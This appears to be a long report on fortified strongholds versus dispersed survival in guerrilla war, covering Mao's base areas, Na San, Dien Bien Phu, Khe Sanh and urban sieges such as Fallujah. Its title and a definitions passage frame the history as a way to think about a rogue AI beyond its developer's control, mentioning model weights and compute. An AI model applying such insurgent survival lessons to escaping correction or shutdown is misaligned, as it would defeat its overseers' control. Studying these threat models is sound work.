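# Fortified Strongholds and Dispersed Survival in Guerrilla War, and What They Suggest about a Rogue AI

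## What counts as a stronghold, as dispersal and as success

Insurgents are armed groups that fight a government from inside the country it rules, nearly always with fewer people and worse weapons than the government's army. Some have dug in and defended a town, a valley or a mountain. Others have split into small bands, lived among civilians and avoided battle. Armies have often destroyed the forces that defended a fixed place, because they could surround and shell it. Forces that scattered have sometimes lasted for decades, but many never came close to governing the country.

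Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, found that guerrilla wars between 1944 and 2008 lasted more than twice as long as other civil wars, and that governments tended to win them. They are less confident in the finding about winners than in the one about length. They conclude that guerrilla methods help a rebellion start and keep going but do little for its chances of victory. How far we can rely on that conclusion depends partly on definitions. A mountain district where guerrillas collect taxes may or may not count as a stronghold, and a group that still exists after forty years has succeeded if success means survival but failed if it means victory.

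### The terms

An *insurgency* is an organised armed campaign by a non-state group to overthrow a government, break away from it or force it to change. The FARC, a Marxist rural army, waged one in Colombia from 1964 until a peace agreement in 2016. The *incumbent* is the government that an insurgency fights, in this case Colombia's. *Guerrilla warfare* is a way of fighting in which small, mobile, lightly armed groups raid and ambush and avoid pitched battle, as Fidel Castro's band did in the mountains of eastern Cuba in 1957.

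Insurgents have other ways to fight. In *Lessons from Insurgent Warfare*, Seth Jones, then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Manea (2017) that the main ones are guerrilla war, which wears down the government's political will; conventional battle, which aims to defeat its army outright; and punishment of civilians they suspect of helping the other side. He said insurgent groups have combined these in different ways.

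Scholars also classify whole wars. In an *irregular war*, lightly armed rebels use guerrilla methods against a stronger regular army. Balcells and Kalyvas gave the Taliban's war in Afghanistan as an example, seven years before the Taliban took Kabul. In a *conventional civil war*, both sides have heavy weapons and fight along front lines, as in Libya in 2011, where NATO aircraft made up for what the rebels lacked. They put wars in which both sides are weak, like the fighting between Liberia's militias, in a separate class. These labels depend on how the two sides compare, so the same rebels with the same rifles would be in a different type of war if the government's army collapsed.

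A *stronghold* is a fixed place that a force fortifies and means to hold against attack. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shiite militia, fortified villages near the Israeli border and fought for them during a 34-day campaign in 2006. A *redoubt* is a stronghold of last resort, such as the Tora Bora caves in eastern Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda fighters made a stand in December 2001. *Territorial control* is the ability to keep the enemy out of an area and to rule the people in it. The Islamic State had this control in the Iraqi city of Mosul for most of the time between 2014 and 2017.

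A *base area* is territory inside the contested country where insurgents can train, tax and govern. Mao Zedong gave the classic account in his 1938 essay "Problems of Strategy in Guerrilla War Against Japan" (in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*), when the Chinese Communist forces he led were fighting behind Japanese lines from places such as the Wutai mountains in northern China. An ordinary army has a rear, where it rests, trains and stores food. Guerrillas behind enemy lines have to create their own, and a base area serves that purpose. Mao distinguished it from a guerrilla zone, which the guerrillas hold while they are present and the enemy's local administration takes back when they leave. A zone becomes a base only after the guerrillas have beaten the enemy's troops there, broken that administration and set up their own. Above all, a base needs room for manoeuvre, and Mao doubted that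 a country as small as Belgium could offer it.

A *sanctuary* is a place, often across a border, where the enemy cannot or will not pursue. The Taliban kept their command in Pakistan while they fought in Afghanistan. Jones said he had looked across many insurgencies and found no strong statistical link between having a sanctuary and either winning or losing. Manea had asked him about the American general Anthony Zinni's view that sanctuaries were why "we have never been able to defeat insurgents".

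*Dispersal* means spreading people, weapons and leadership over many hidden places so that no single attack can destroy them all. The Provisional IRA moved towards dispersal in the late 1970s by reorganising many of its members in Northern Ireland into small cells that knew little about one another.

The comparison with AI needs three more terms. A *rogue AI* is an AI system that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and that they can no longer correct or shut down, such as a model running on servers its developer cannot reach. This is close to the European Union's wording on loss of control, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) is stricter, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *Model weights* are the file of numbers that makes up a trained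 AI model. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run a copy of the model, as is the case with open models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek. *Compute* is the specialised chips that AI models need and the power to run them, such as a data centre full of Nvidia processors.

### Holding ground, massing and hiding

A guerrilla force makes three separate decisions, and much confusion about guerrilla war comes from treating them as one. The force decides whether to hold ground, which means defending a place under attack instead of giving it up. It also decides whether to mass, which means bringing scattered units together for a battle, and whether to hide, so that the enemy cannot tell where its fighters are or who they are.

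The political scientist Stephen Biddle has described two pure cases, which Maher quotes in a *Land Power Library* review for the Australian Army. A "Fabian" force, named after the Roman general who wore Hannibal down by avoiding battle, defends nothing, never gathers in one place, hides among civilians and does without heavy weapons even when it could have them. A "Napoleonic" force insists on decisive battle for ground, masses its troops at the point of attack, wears uniform and prefers the heaviest weapons it can get. Most real forces fall between the two and move along the scale as their circumstances change.

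The decisions go together at the two poles, but in between a force can make one without the other. The guerrilla base in the Wutai mountains is an example. Japanese commanders sent four or five expeditions against it, each in several columns, sometimes as many as seven, advancing at once from different directions. Mao wanted small detachments to pin down most of the columns while the main force gathered against one and ambushed it on the march. The Japanese would generally get as far as the towns. The guerrillas would then surround them there, cut the roads and the grain supply, attack the garrisons when they pulled out, and turn to another column. Villagers were to harvest the crops as soon as they ripened, so that the invaders found no food.

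Mao claimed that these tactics had often worked, but he was a party leader instructing his own commanders in wartime, so his claim deserves some skepticism. The logic of the tactics is still clear. The guerrillas meant to keep the region but were willing to lose any town in it for a while. They massed for the ambush and then moved on. A movement can therefore hold a base area for years without defending a stronghold.

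Hezbollah combined these elements differently in 2006. Its fighters defended particular villages, but in small numbers and from concealed positions, and they used modern anti-tank missiles to do some of what an earlier army would have needed massed troops to do.

Mao also accepted dispersal, provided that each unit knew its task, its area, its time limit and where to reassemble. He rejected roaming without a base, writing that history had known many peasant wars of such "roving rebels" and that none had succeeded. This was polemic, and he gave no count to support it. Li Zicheng, the most famous of the rovers, did take Beijing in 1644, though he lost it within about six weeks. Still, Mao distinguished guerrillas who spread out around a base from those who have no base to return to, a difference that the word "dispersal" tends to obscure.

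Kalyvas (2018), in *Jihadi Rebels in Civil War*, treats insurgency as a contest for territory and argues that groups go underground when they are too weak against the state to take and rule any. The same group may hold territory openly in one place and work in secret in another, as the Islamic State did when it governed Mosul while sponsoring attacks in Western Europe. If Kalyvas is right, a poor record for hidden movements partly reflects how weak they were to begin with, and hiding may deserve less of the blame than it gets.

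### Four results

"Success" is too vague a word for what an insurgency can achieve, so this report distinguishes four outcomes. Survival means the organisation still exists and can still fight. Concessions are changes the government grants, such as a reform, an amnesty or a share in office. Control of a region means the insurgents govern part of the country, whether or not anyone recognises them. Rule of the country means they have replaced the government. From here on, "power" means control of a region or rule of the country.

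Balcells and Kalyvas use a coarser scale, with only incumbent victory, draw and rebel victory. The table sets the two side by side.

| Result for the insurgents | Example | Where it would fall on Balcells and Kalyvas's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The ELN, a Colombian group that took up arms in the 1960s and was still fighting in 2024 | No outcome while the war goes on; incumbent victory if it ends without concessions |
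| Concessions | The IRA, whose prisoners went free early under the 1998 peace agreement | Draw |
| Control of a region | The Houthis in north-western Yemen | No category of its own; it depends on how the war ends |
| Rule of the country | The Taliban in 2021 | Rebel victory |

The fit is loose, which affects any count of wins. Balcells and Kalyvas put a movement that survives its war but gains nothing in the same class as one that the army destroyed. They also code the political terms on which a war ended rather than who was ahead militarily. They sort wars into types partly by the military strength of the two sides, and a purely military measure of who won would depend on that same strength. Military and political results can also differ. In Algeria's war of independence, the rebels lost on the battlefield but won independence.

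The results also don't come in a fixed order. The IRA won concessions without ever governing a region, while the Islamic State governed one, lost it and went back to hiding. How successful a group appears also depends largely on when one looks. An observer in 2014 would have credited the Taliban with survival and some rural districts, but seven years later they controlled the whole state.

### Mao's three stages

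The best-known account of how a weak side might get from survival to power is "On Protracted War", Mao's 1938 lectures. Mao disagreed both with Chinese who thought Japan was bound to conquer China and with those who hoped for a quick Chinese victory. He argued that Japan was much stronger but small and short of men, materials and foreign support, while China was weak but vast and could expect foreign help. He thought the balance would therefore shift toward China over time if it could hold out. He expected the war to pass through three stages.

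In the first stage, Japan attacks and China defends. Mao estimated that the Japanese would need at least fifty divisions, about a million and a half men, to take and link up their main objectives. He thought the Chinese should rely mainly on mobile warfare, in which regular troops manoeuvre over long distances and strike where they can, supported by guerrilla war and the defence of fixed positions.

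The second stage is stalemate. Japan runs short of troops, halts and tries to keep what it has taken. Guerrilla warfare becomes the main form of fighting. Large numbers of regular soldiers slip behind enemy lines and spread out, and base areas multiply until, if all goes well, the Japanese hold perhaps a third of the territory they had occupied. Mao expected this stage to be long and the most painful of the three, and thought it would decide the war.

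The last stage is the counter-offensive. Mobile warfare by regular forces again becomes the main form of fighting, attacks on fixed positions become important, and guerrillas return to a supporting role. Mao believed that China would need international support and changes inside Japan, in addition to its own strength, to carry this out.

Mao's lectures describe a large country with a regular army already in the field, which turns to guerrilla war in the middle of the conflict. People often remember the doctrine more simply, as defence by guerrilla war, then stalemate, then a counter-offensive by regular armies. That version suits a movement that starts with a few hundred men. It has some basis in his companion essay on guerrilla strategy, where he wrote that guerrilla units must grow in numbers and quality until they can fight as regulars. In both versions guerrilla war keeps the weaker side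 alive while it gathers strength, and other forces win the war. Mao offered the stages as a rough sketch and warned that nobody could predict the war's course. Japan surrendered to the Allies in 1945, before any Chinese counter-offensive on the scale he had described.

By the spring of 1954 the Viet Minh, the Communist-led movement fighting France for control of Vietnam, had the kind of army that Mao's last stage calls for. They won their most famous victory that spring by besieging a French stronghold at Dien Bien Phu, with several divisions and heavy guns in the hills around the valley. Guerrillas tied down French soldiers elsewhere, but a massed army took the stronghold, so the battle cannot show that dispersed forces beat strongholds.

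## Why Na San held and Dien Bien Phu fell

The French built their camp at Dien Bien Phu hoping that the Viet Minh would attack it. A year earlier they had done much the same at Na San, another valley in the highlands of north-western Vietnam, and the plan had worked. The Viet Minh attacked, lost heavily and left. Vo Nguyen Giap commanded the attackers both times, so the two battles are about as close as war comes to a controlled comparison of what decides whether a stronghold survives. In both, the insurgents besieged a stronghold held by the incumbent, which reverses the usual arrangement, but the lessons about supply still apply because any garrison needs food and shells.

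### The air-land base

By 1952 France held Hanoi, the port of Haiphong, most of the Red River delta around them and large areas of the south. The Viet Minh by then had regular divisions with Chinese weapons. After failing to break into the delta in 1951, they turned to the highlands, which had few roads and few French troops. French generals wanted to destroy the Viet Minh divisions but could not easily reach them overland or make them stand and fight.

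The French answer was the air-land base, which Chemins de mémoire's *Indochine 1954*, a history on a French government site, describes as a supply complex built around an airfield and defended by outposts. Paratroopers would seize a valley with an airstrip, deep in enemy country, and transport planes would then bring in artillery, barbed wire and more battalions. Bernard Fall, a political scientist who had travelled with French units in Indochina, wrote in 1964 that the base, as bait, had to be tempting enough for the Communist divisions to attack and strong enough to survive when they did. The attacking infantry would run into mines and machine guns while French aircraft bombed the troops massing behind them. The plan depended on planes being able to keep landing and on the attackers bringing few heavy guns.

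### Three nights at Na San

In October 1952 Giap marched into the north-west and overran the French post at Nghia Lo. General Raoul Salan, then the French commander-in-chief, chose to stop him at Na San, a valley about five kilometres long and half as wide. The historian Goscha, in *The Battle of Điện Biên Phủ*, describes bulldozers clearing the jungle while soldiers laid 5,000 mines and more than 1,000 tons of barbed wire. At the height of the work a plane landed or took off every fifteen minutes, according to *Na San, Battle of*, an entry in a dictionary of the war from the University of Quebec in Montreal (UQAM). Goscha puts the garrison at 12,000 men, while the UQAM entry gives about 20,000. The lower figure fits better with the eleven battalions listed in foreignlegion.info's *1952 Battle of Na San*, since a full battalion had roughly 800 men.

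At Na San, the French held the high ground. They put ten strongpoints on the valley floor around the airstrip and seven larger ones on the surrounding hills, up to two kilometres out. Colonel Jean Gilles, who commanded the camp, kept parachute battalions in reserve beside the runway to retake any hill he lost.

Giap had poor information about the garrison. *Failure in the Margins* (Plating, 2000), a master's thesis on the French airlift, says reports put it at two weak battalions, about 2,000 men. On the night of 23 November, Viet Minh soldiers posing as retreating French auxiliaries talked their way to the gate of one strongpoint and got into its trenches before the defenders drove them out. In the early hours of 1 December, the Viet Minh captured two of the hill positions. Gilles shelled one for three hours, and his paratroopers retook it that morning. They retook the other at about two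 in the afternoon, partly with bayonets. Foreignlegion.info points out that if the Viet Minh had kept those hills, they could have put anti-aircraft guns there and shelled the airstrip accurately.

The next night the Viet Minh launched their general assault against two other strongpoints and failed at both. The French counted nearly 600 Viet Minh dead in front of the two strongpoints and had lost eleven of their own men. Giap called off the battle on 2 December. He lacked the artillery to break such a position and the transport to bring it up, and he could not close the runway. The website foreignlegion.info gives his losses as at least 1,000 killed, plus many more wounded or taken prisoner, while Plating gives 7,000 casualties of all kinds. Both figures can be right only if the number of dead was well above 1,000.

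Sources disagree about whether Na San was worth holding. foreignlegion.info calls it a clear victory that made Giap cancel an invasion of Laos. Goscha calls it pyrrhic, because the Viet Minh went round the camp and by April 1953 were in the hills above the Laotian royal capital. In Plating's account, Giap pressed on towards Laos straight after the battle and stopped when he outran his supplies, which suggests that the garrison had less to do with even the delay. In August 1953 the French flew out the garrison, which had held the camp without controlling the country around it. Gilles reportedly told his staff, "Never, ever again, should we get into a similar situation."

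### Navarre's plan and the valley

General Henri Navarre replaced Salan in May 1953, with orders to weaken the Viet Minh enough for France to negotiate an "honourable exit". He proposed to avoid big battles in the northern highlands for a year. Meanwhile he would secure the delta, build up the allied Vietnamese army and clear the Viet Minh from the coast of south-central Vietnam in Operation Atlante. He would attack in the north from the autumn of 1954.

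The plan left out Laos. Navarre asked in July whether he had to defend it and got no clear answer for months. He had already landed the troops when the government relieved him of the duty to defend northern Laos, a decision that Shull (1999) dates to 4 December in *The Battle of Dien Bien Phu*, a US Army War College paper.

On 20 November 1953 French paratroopers dropped on Dien Bien Phu, near the Laotian border, and within three days 4,560 of them held the valley. Navarre acted because a Viet Minh division was marching on Lai Chau, the last French-held centre in the far north-west. He wanted the base to block the route to Laos and to send mobile columns into the enemy's rear. He was also ready to fight another defensive battle like Na San there if Giap attacked. According to Shull, he expected to face a single division, because he did not believe the Viet Minh could feed more than one so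 far from their depots.

Some of his officers had doubts. The staff of General René Cogny, who commanded in the north, objected strongly on 4 November, and so did the colonel in charge of air transport, who disliked that the plan depended wholly on his planes. Cogny's own position is less clear. Shull writes that he suggested Dien Bien Phu as a base and later opposed the plan, and Goscha quotes him as saying, "I want a clash at Điện Biên Phủ."

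The valley at Dien Bien Phu was the largest in the region, up to 17 kilometres long and 7 wide. Its size suited aircraft, but it was too large for the garrison to hold the surrounding heights the way Gilles had held the hills at Na San. The garrison's outer strongpoints stood on lower hills, and Fall notes that four of the eight lay one to three miles from the centre, too far apart to form a continuous line.

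The French also could not fortify the camp properly. Major André Sudrat, the chief engineer, calculated that protecting twelve battalions against 105-millimetre howitzers, the standard heavy field gun on both sides, would take 36,000 tons of materials. Flying that in would have occupied every transport plane in Indochina for five months. He got about 3,300 tons, and decided to protect the command post, the signal centre and the hospital's X-ray room. The columns sent out to raid the enemy's rear mostly had to fight their way back. The garrison had taken more than 1,000 casualties before the siege proper began.

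### Guns in the hills

Giap had sent intelligence teams back to Na San to study the abandoned camp. According to Goscha, Giap and his Chinese advisers concluded that to take another camp like it they would need far more artillery, accurately aimed, to wreck the airstrip; anti-aircraft guns to keep supply planes away; trucks to carry weapons from China; tens of thousands of labourers to mend the roads and carry loads where trucks could not go; and enough rice and medicine for a long fight.

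About 600 trucks carried the Viet Minh's heavy weapons to a road junction at Tuan Giao, where technicians took the guns apart. Men and animals dragged the pieces into the hills around Dien Bien Phu, and other crews reassembled them in hidden positions. French bombers flew over the route constantly but destroyed only 32 of the trucks, fewer than went off the mountain roads by accident. More than 260,000 people worked as porters, many of them pushing bicycles loaded with rice, and at least half of the porters and road workers were women. The party had conscripted these workers, and it took rice by force when it could not buy it or persuade people to give it. The party's own earlier campaigns had already brought famine to the region.

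Giap planned a hard, fast attack in late January, to have a victory when the great powers met in Berlin on 25 January. He called it off at the last moment because some of his artillery had not arrived and the French perimeter was stronger than he had thought. He chose a slow siege instead. The decision disappointed his troops and alarmed his quartermasters, who had struggled to find 6,000 tons of rice for a short battle and now needed at least twice that. They eventually gathered 25,000 tons.

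The delay gave Navarre time too. He knew in early January that heavy guns were arriving, and Goscha thinks his refusal to cancel Atlante and send its troops to the valley cost him the battle. Giap made that choice harder by striking in the Central Highlands, sending a division briefly into Laos and slipping battalions back into the delta. Shull estimates that more than half of the 189,000 men in the French expeditionary force were already tied down guarding towns, bases and local districts. Giap had gathered more than half of his army around the valley.

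Sources disagree about how large a part China played in the battle. In a Hoover Institution essay, Miles Maochun Yu writes that Chinese generals directed Giap's every order. Darryl Scarborough, in Small Wars Journal's *Dien Bien Phu* (2025), credits China with over 100 heavy guns and more than 60,000 shells, and says Giap adopted his advisers' method of steady attack after intense debate. Goscha describes joint planning in which Giap made the decision to wait. Zasloff, in a RAND study, estimated Chinese aid at less than 20 percent of Viet Minh supplies and thought it impossible to judge whether they could have won without it. But his figure covers the whole war from 1946, and the aid began only in 1950. It is also a poor guide to which supplies mattered, since Vietnamese peasants could grow and carry rice but the Viet Minh could not make howitzers.

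### Fifty-six days

Viet Minh artillery opened fire on Dien Bien Phu at 5:10 p.m. on 13 March 1954. About 51,000 Viet Minh regulars surrounded a garrison of just under 11,000. Béatrice, an outpost held by a well-regarded Foreign Legion battalion, fell that night, and Gabrielle fell soon after. Within days, some Thai soldiers had deserted a third outpost, Anne-Marie, and the French had lost the whole northern end of the camp.

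Colonel Charles Piroth, who commanded the French artillery, had promised to silence any Viet Minh gun before it could fire three rounds. His guns failed to do so, and he killed himself within days of the start of the battle. His crews worked in open pits, which let them fire in every direction but left them exposed. The Viet Minh had dug their guns into the hillsides and camouflaged them so well that Fall doubted the French ever knocked out more than a handful.

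The airstrip was the garrison's main loss in that first week. Shull says it was unusable for supply flights by 14 March, while Goscha says it was largely unusable four days into the battle. A few planes still landed to pick up the wounded until 26 March. After that, everything arrived by parachute.

Giap's men spent the second half of March digging a network of trenches, day and night, so they could get close to the French wire under cover. On 30 March they attacked the hills on the east side of the camp and gained ground for two days before French counter-attacks drove them back. Giap halted the assault on 6 April and asked for fresh recruits. By the end of the month he was complaining to his political officers of "rightist negative thinking", a party phrase that Goscha takes to mean exhaustion, fear and disobedience. The party held three days of study sessions in response.

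The trenches kept advancing. The final attack began on 1 May, with Soviet rocket launchers joining the artillery towards the end. On the night of 6 May the besiegers set off 3,000 pounds of explosive in a tunnel under one of the last hill positions. General Christian de Castries, the camp's commander, stopped fighting the next afternoon. About a thousand men in the southern outpost tried to break out and failed. Fall counted 73 who escaped.

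According to Chemins de mémoire, the French side had 1,142 men reported dead, 1,606 missing and 4,436 wounded by 5 May, and suffered another 700 to 1,000 losses in the last two days. The Viet Minh took just over 10,000 prisoners, about 60 percent of whom died in captivity. Other figures vary more between sources.

| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Troops who fought on the French side, including those parachuted in | Fall: 15,094 | Goscha: 16,000 |
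| Supplies the garrison needed each day | Shull: 150 tons | Fall: 200 tons |
| Viet Minh dead, wounded and missing | Official Vietnamese count: 13,930 | Navarre's claim, as Fall reports it: close to 25,000 |

Goscha thinks a French intelligence estimate of about 20,000 Viet Minh soldiers lost is closer to the truth than the official count. He would add thousands of porters, whom none of the military totals include.

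### What keeps a besieged garrison alive

A garrison can hold out as long as its stores and the supplies and men that reach it make up for what it uses and loses. Suppose it starts with S tons of supplies and uses N tons a day, while its own side sends D tons a day, of which a fraction f is destroyed or captured. If (1 − f) × D is at least N, the supplies never run out. Otherwise they last S ÷ (N − (1 − f) × D) days.

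Plating puts the total dropped during the siege at between 6,400 and 6,900 tons, or 114 to 123 tons a day. After crews learned to use delayed-opening parachutes, about a fifth of the drops still went astray. Subtracting a fifth leaves 91 to 99 tons a day, close to Shull's estimate that roughly 100 tons a day reached the garrison. Fall says the camp had about eight days of supplies when the siege began, which is 1,200 tons at Shull's figure of 150 tons for daily need. With a shortfall of about 50 tons a day, that stock should have run out in 24 days. The garrison lasted 56 days by using less. It rationed ammunition throughout, and by 29 April the men were on half rations.

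The camp fell because the quantities in this sum depend on one another. Each outpost the Viet Minh took brought their guns closer and shrank the area into which planes could drop supplies. On 27 March, anti-aircraft fire forced pilots up from about 2,500 feet to 6,500, and more loads missed. With fewer shells, the garrison found it harder to hold the next outpost. By the end, the main position covered less than a square mile, and Fall says most of the supplies were landing among the besiegers. The French had 420 aircraft in all of Indochina. They lost 62 in connection with the battle, and another 167 were hit.

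The French also ran short of men. They parachuted in 4,291 reinforcements, but by 28 April only 3,250 infantrymen were fit to fight. Another three or four thousand had given up fighting and dug themselves into the riverbank, where they went on eating the camp's food. No relief column could realistically reach the camp from Hanoi or Laos. The only remaining source of help was the United States, where Admiral Arthur Radford proposed sending up to 98 heavy bombers. President Eisenhower would not act without the support of Congress and allies, and he did not get it.

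A besieger has to meet the same condition. At Na San the attackers withdrew hungry and exhausted within a week of their last assault, while the garrison was still receiving supplies. Plating argues that Giap came close to failing again at Dien Bien Phu. French intelligence counted 15,000 howitzer shells reaching the Viet Minh between mid-December and 4 April, but French gunners estimated that 30,000 hit the camp. Even assuming that Chinese deliveries more than doubled after 4 April, Plating finds a gap, which he thinks the Viet Minh filled with French shells parachuted to the wrong side. His argument depends on a French count of enemy convoys, and the gap disappears if that count missed one shell in four. There is firmer evidence that Giap was short of willing infantry, since he broke off his April assault to find recruits.

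### Lessons, and a test at Khe Sanh

French officers had plenty of information about the enemy's movements, much of it from intercepted radio messages, but they misjudged what it meant. Navarre thought of supply in terms of roads and engines and did not believe that porters, bicycles and a few hundred trucks could sustain a siege in the mountains. He had also put his men where the French could not reach them by land. Fall concluded that an encircled force, however brave, "will succumb if its support system fails". In War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, Marshall McGurk rereads Fall's later book on the siege and adds that quarrels among Navarre, Cogny and de Castries disrupted everything from aircraft sorties to the order in which supplies arrived.

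Giap (1964), in *Dien Bien Phu*, was proud that his army had won "not in small ambushes or minor engagements but in modern battles". He had been wary of such battles for years. Gill, in *Strategy of the Vietnamese Liberation*, explains that the Viet Minh had avoided trench warfare only because they were underarmed. At Na San, Giap had attacked a fortified camp without the means to take it and failed. At Dien Bien Phu he had the means, because of months of preparation and Chinese guns, but he still lost perhaps two-fifths as many soldiers in the assaults as he had around the valley in March. Goscha says no other anti-colonial movement of the century repeated the feat.

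Khe Sanh, a US Marine base near the Laotian border, is a useful test of these lessons because it too was isolated. In January 1968, about 20,000 North Vietnamese soldiers surrounded some 6,000 Marines there. The Military.com article *North Vietnam's Best General Beat France at Dien Bien Phu, Then Failed* explains why the base survived for 77 days until a relief force reopened the road. The Marines held three of the hills overlooking it, and big supply bases lay only 28 miles away. Helicopters flew in under fire, and when the runway became too dangerous, transport planes flew in low and used parachutes to pull out their cargo without landing. On the second day of fighting, a rocket blew up 1,500 tons of ammunition, as much as the garrison at Dien Bien Phu had needed in supplies of every kind for ten days, but the base kept fighting. American aircraft dropped more than 75,000 tons of bombs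 on the besiegers. About 500 Americans died. Estimates of North Vietnamese dead range from 5,000 to over 10,000.

So a garrison without a road can survive if its side can keep the air route open and hit the besieger's guns and supplies. But the siege supports that conclusion only if Hanoi was really trying to take the base, and historians disagree about whether it was. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, believed so, and the Military.com article also presents the siege as Giap's attempt to repeat 1954. Others see a feint, meant to draw American troops and attention away from the towns across South Vietnam that Communist forces attacked in the Tet Offensive at the end of January. The timing fits a feint, and the size of the force may too, since it outnumbered the defenders by about three to one, compared with nearly five to one at Dien Bien Phu.

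Giap told the journalist Stanley Karnow in 1990 that he had never aimed to drive the Americans out by force, only to break their government's will. But he was talking about the war as a whole, 22 years after Khe Sanh, and he had a reason to play down the siege's failure. An army can also begin a siege as a diversion and intend to finish it if the chance comes. If Hanoi never made its full effort, Khe Sanh still shows that American air supply worked under heavy fire, but we cannot know from it whether the base would have withstood everything Giap could have sent. The Americans abandoned the base in the summer of 1968, much as the French had abandoned Na San.

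### Why one garrison decided a war

France lost only a small share of its forces at Dien Bien Phu, and reinforcements soon made up the numbers. Chemins de mémoire puts the loss at under 3.3 percent of the 450,000 men France and its allies had in Indochina, and Fall puts it at 5 percent. Navarre even claimed a strategic success, arguing that the battle had protected Laos and kept 33 Viet Minh battalions away from the delta. His claim about Laos is weak, because Giap had sent a division there and back while he prepared the siege.

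The battle mattered because the French government had already decided to negotiate. It had never been willing to commit much to the war. A 1950 law kept conscripts out of Indochina, and by 1954 the United States was covering about 80 percent of the cost. In November 1953 Prime Minister Joseph Laniel said publicly that he would accept an honourable settlement, and the same month Ho Chi Minh, the Viet Minh's leader, told a Swedish newspaper that he was willing to talk. Each side wanted a victory first so that it could bargain from strength. Once the powers had agreed to discuss Indochina at a conference in Geneva in the spring of 1954, China sharply sped up its deliveries to Giap, and the date of the battle became as important as its result. Giap launched his last offensive when the delegates were already in Geneva, and the camp fell just as they were turning to Indochina.

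The French public had mostly ignored the war until the surrender gave it a clear defeat to react to. Laniel's government fell on 12 June. His successor, Pierre Mendès-France, had publicly committed to a quick settlement, and the two sides signed a ceasefire on 21 July.

The Viet Minh settled for less than their victory seemed likely to bring. China and the Soviet Union pressed them to compromise, and they feared that the Americans would step in. The party's leaders also admitted in private that their army could not yet beat the French across all of Indochina, and Goscha thinks the campaign had pushed their own population close to breaking point. They accepted a border at the 17th parallel, which gave them the northern half of Vietnam, and a declaration promising national elections in two years. Neither the United States nor the government in the south signed the declaration, and the elections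 never took place.

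## How insurgents lose fortified cities

Insurgents who hold a city usually end up surrounded by an army, as the French were at Dien Bien Phu. They have no transport planes, so once surrounded they live on what they stored beforehand. Insurgents lost this way at Fallujah and Mosul in Iraq and at Marawi in the Philippines. So did the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in northern and eastern Sri Lanka. Hamas's war in Gaza is harder to classify.

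### Why they dig in

A city gives a weak force cover that it could not build itself. Fallujah in 2004 had more than 50,000 buildings, most of them two-storey concrete houses, in about 25 square kilometres. Insurgents there knocked holes through walls to move between houses unseen, dug tunnels under the floors and kept ammunition in schools and mosques, according to a case study by Spencer, Geroux and Collins (2023) for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In Marawi, residents had already built much of this cover. Clan feuds were so common that families built in poured concrete, with basements and tunnels for shelter, according to the Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Case Study 8*. Urban fighting can cause three to six times as many casualties as fighting elsewhere and use four times the ammunition, according to Canadian army doctrine cited by Spencer and colleagues.

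The residents also protect the defenders if the attacker is unwilling to kill civilians or fears the publicity. US Marines first attacked Fallujah in April 2004. According to a history from Marine Corps University, insurgents fought from mosques, and after one was destroyed, a story spread that the Marines had deliberately killed civilians. There was no evidence for this, but Iraq's provisional leaders already feared uprisings in other cities, and they pressed the American occupation authority to stop. Headquarters suspended the offensive on 9 April. The Americans then handed the city to a local Iraqi brigade, but many of its men deserted or joined the insurgents, and Fallujah stayed in insurgent hands for another six months.

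Cities bring in money as well. The Islamic State captured Mosul in five days in June 2014, and Spencer and Geroux (2021) describe the city as the group's main economic hub and de facto capital. Pinney recounts in *Can the Sri Lanka Army be Described as a Counterinsurgency Force?* that the Tamil Tigers levied taxes and ran police, courts and public services. They hoped these institutions would either become the basis of an independent state or strengthen their position in talks about sharing power.

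Holding a city also makes a claim to statehood believable. After Mosul fell, the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, could present himself as head of a restored caliphate, and Kalyvas notes that armed groups across the Middle East, North Africa and Central Asia aligned themselves with him. But that prestige also gives the enemy a reason to attack. Spencer and Geroux point out that a city without military value gains it once one side gives the city political value, and that Baghdadi's claims for Mosul forced the coalition to take it. Kalyvas similarly argues that when the Marxist rebels of the Cold War became a credible threat, governments fought them harder, often with foreign help, and usually won.

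### How an army takes a city back

An army that wants to retake a city starts by cutting it off. In April 2004 the Marines had checkpoints around Fallujah, but they were so far apart that insurgents came and went between them. For the second attack, in November, the Americans had enough troops, including British and Iraqi units, to watch the whole perimeter, and they sent units to close crossing points on the Syrian border. By the end the defenders had run out of men, ammunition, food and water. At Mosul, aircraft disabled the five bridges over the Tigris so that the Islamic State could not easily move fighters between the two halves of the city. At Marawi, navy boats patrolled the lake on the city's southern edge. According to the Dupuy Institute's summary of his work, the military writer Amos Fox describes the modern siege as isolating the enemy while attacking from several sides, with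 or without a full blockade.

Next the army has to decide what to do about the people inside. Before the second attack on Fallujah, the coalition spent weeks urging residents to leave, and only about 30,000 of at least 250,000 remained when the attack began. At Mosul the Iraqi government feared a refugee crisis in a city of more than a million and told families to stay put, according to an Associated Press investigation in VOA's *Cost of Victory in Mosul*, but Spencer and Geroux say the messages told families to leave or hide. The Islamic State took thousands of people with it as it retreated, and packed hundreds of families into schools and government buildings.

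The attackers then have to break in, preferably where the defenders do not expect it. At Fallujah the coalition built a fake base, made small attacks on the outskirts and bombed the south and south-east for twelve hours, and the insurgents put their strongest defences there. The main force attacked from the north, over a railway embankment. A separate force had already seized two bridges and the hospital, which the insurgents were using as a headquarters. The Philippine army did worse at first in Marawi. It sent troops straight over the bridges into the eastern half, where fighters in the surrounding buildings pinned them down. After a few days, commanders pulled them back and planned a new attack from the north-east. Bajo, in *Fighting in Cities*, blames much of this on the army's long experience of fighting rebels in jungles and mountains, which had left it unready for a city.

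Clearing buildings takes most of the time. The usual order at Fallujah was an air strike, then artillery or mortars, then tanks and infantry moving up the street together, and finally infantry and engineers breaking into each house. The insurgents fought from inside the houses in groups of four to twelve. One Marine tank company fired close to 1,600 shells in eight days, mostly at targets less than 200 metres away.

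In Marawi, the special forces companies in the central sector cleared about three buildings a day. The Marines beside them at first withdrew 200 metres before each air strike. The defenders learned to follow them, shelter from the strike in the basements of the buildings the Marines had left, and go back upstairs before the Marines returned. An army officer persuaded the Marines that withdrawing 50 metres was enough among concrete walls, and the advance sped up.

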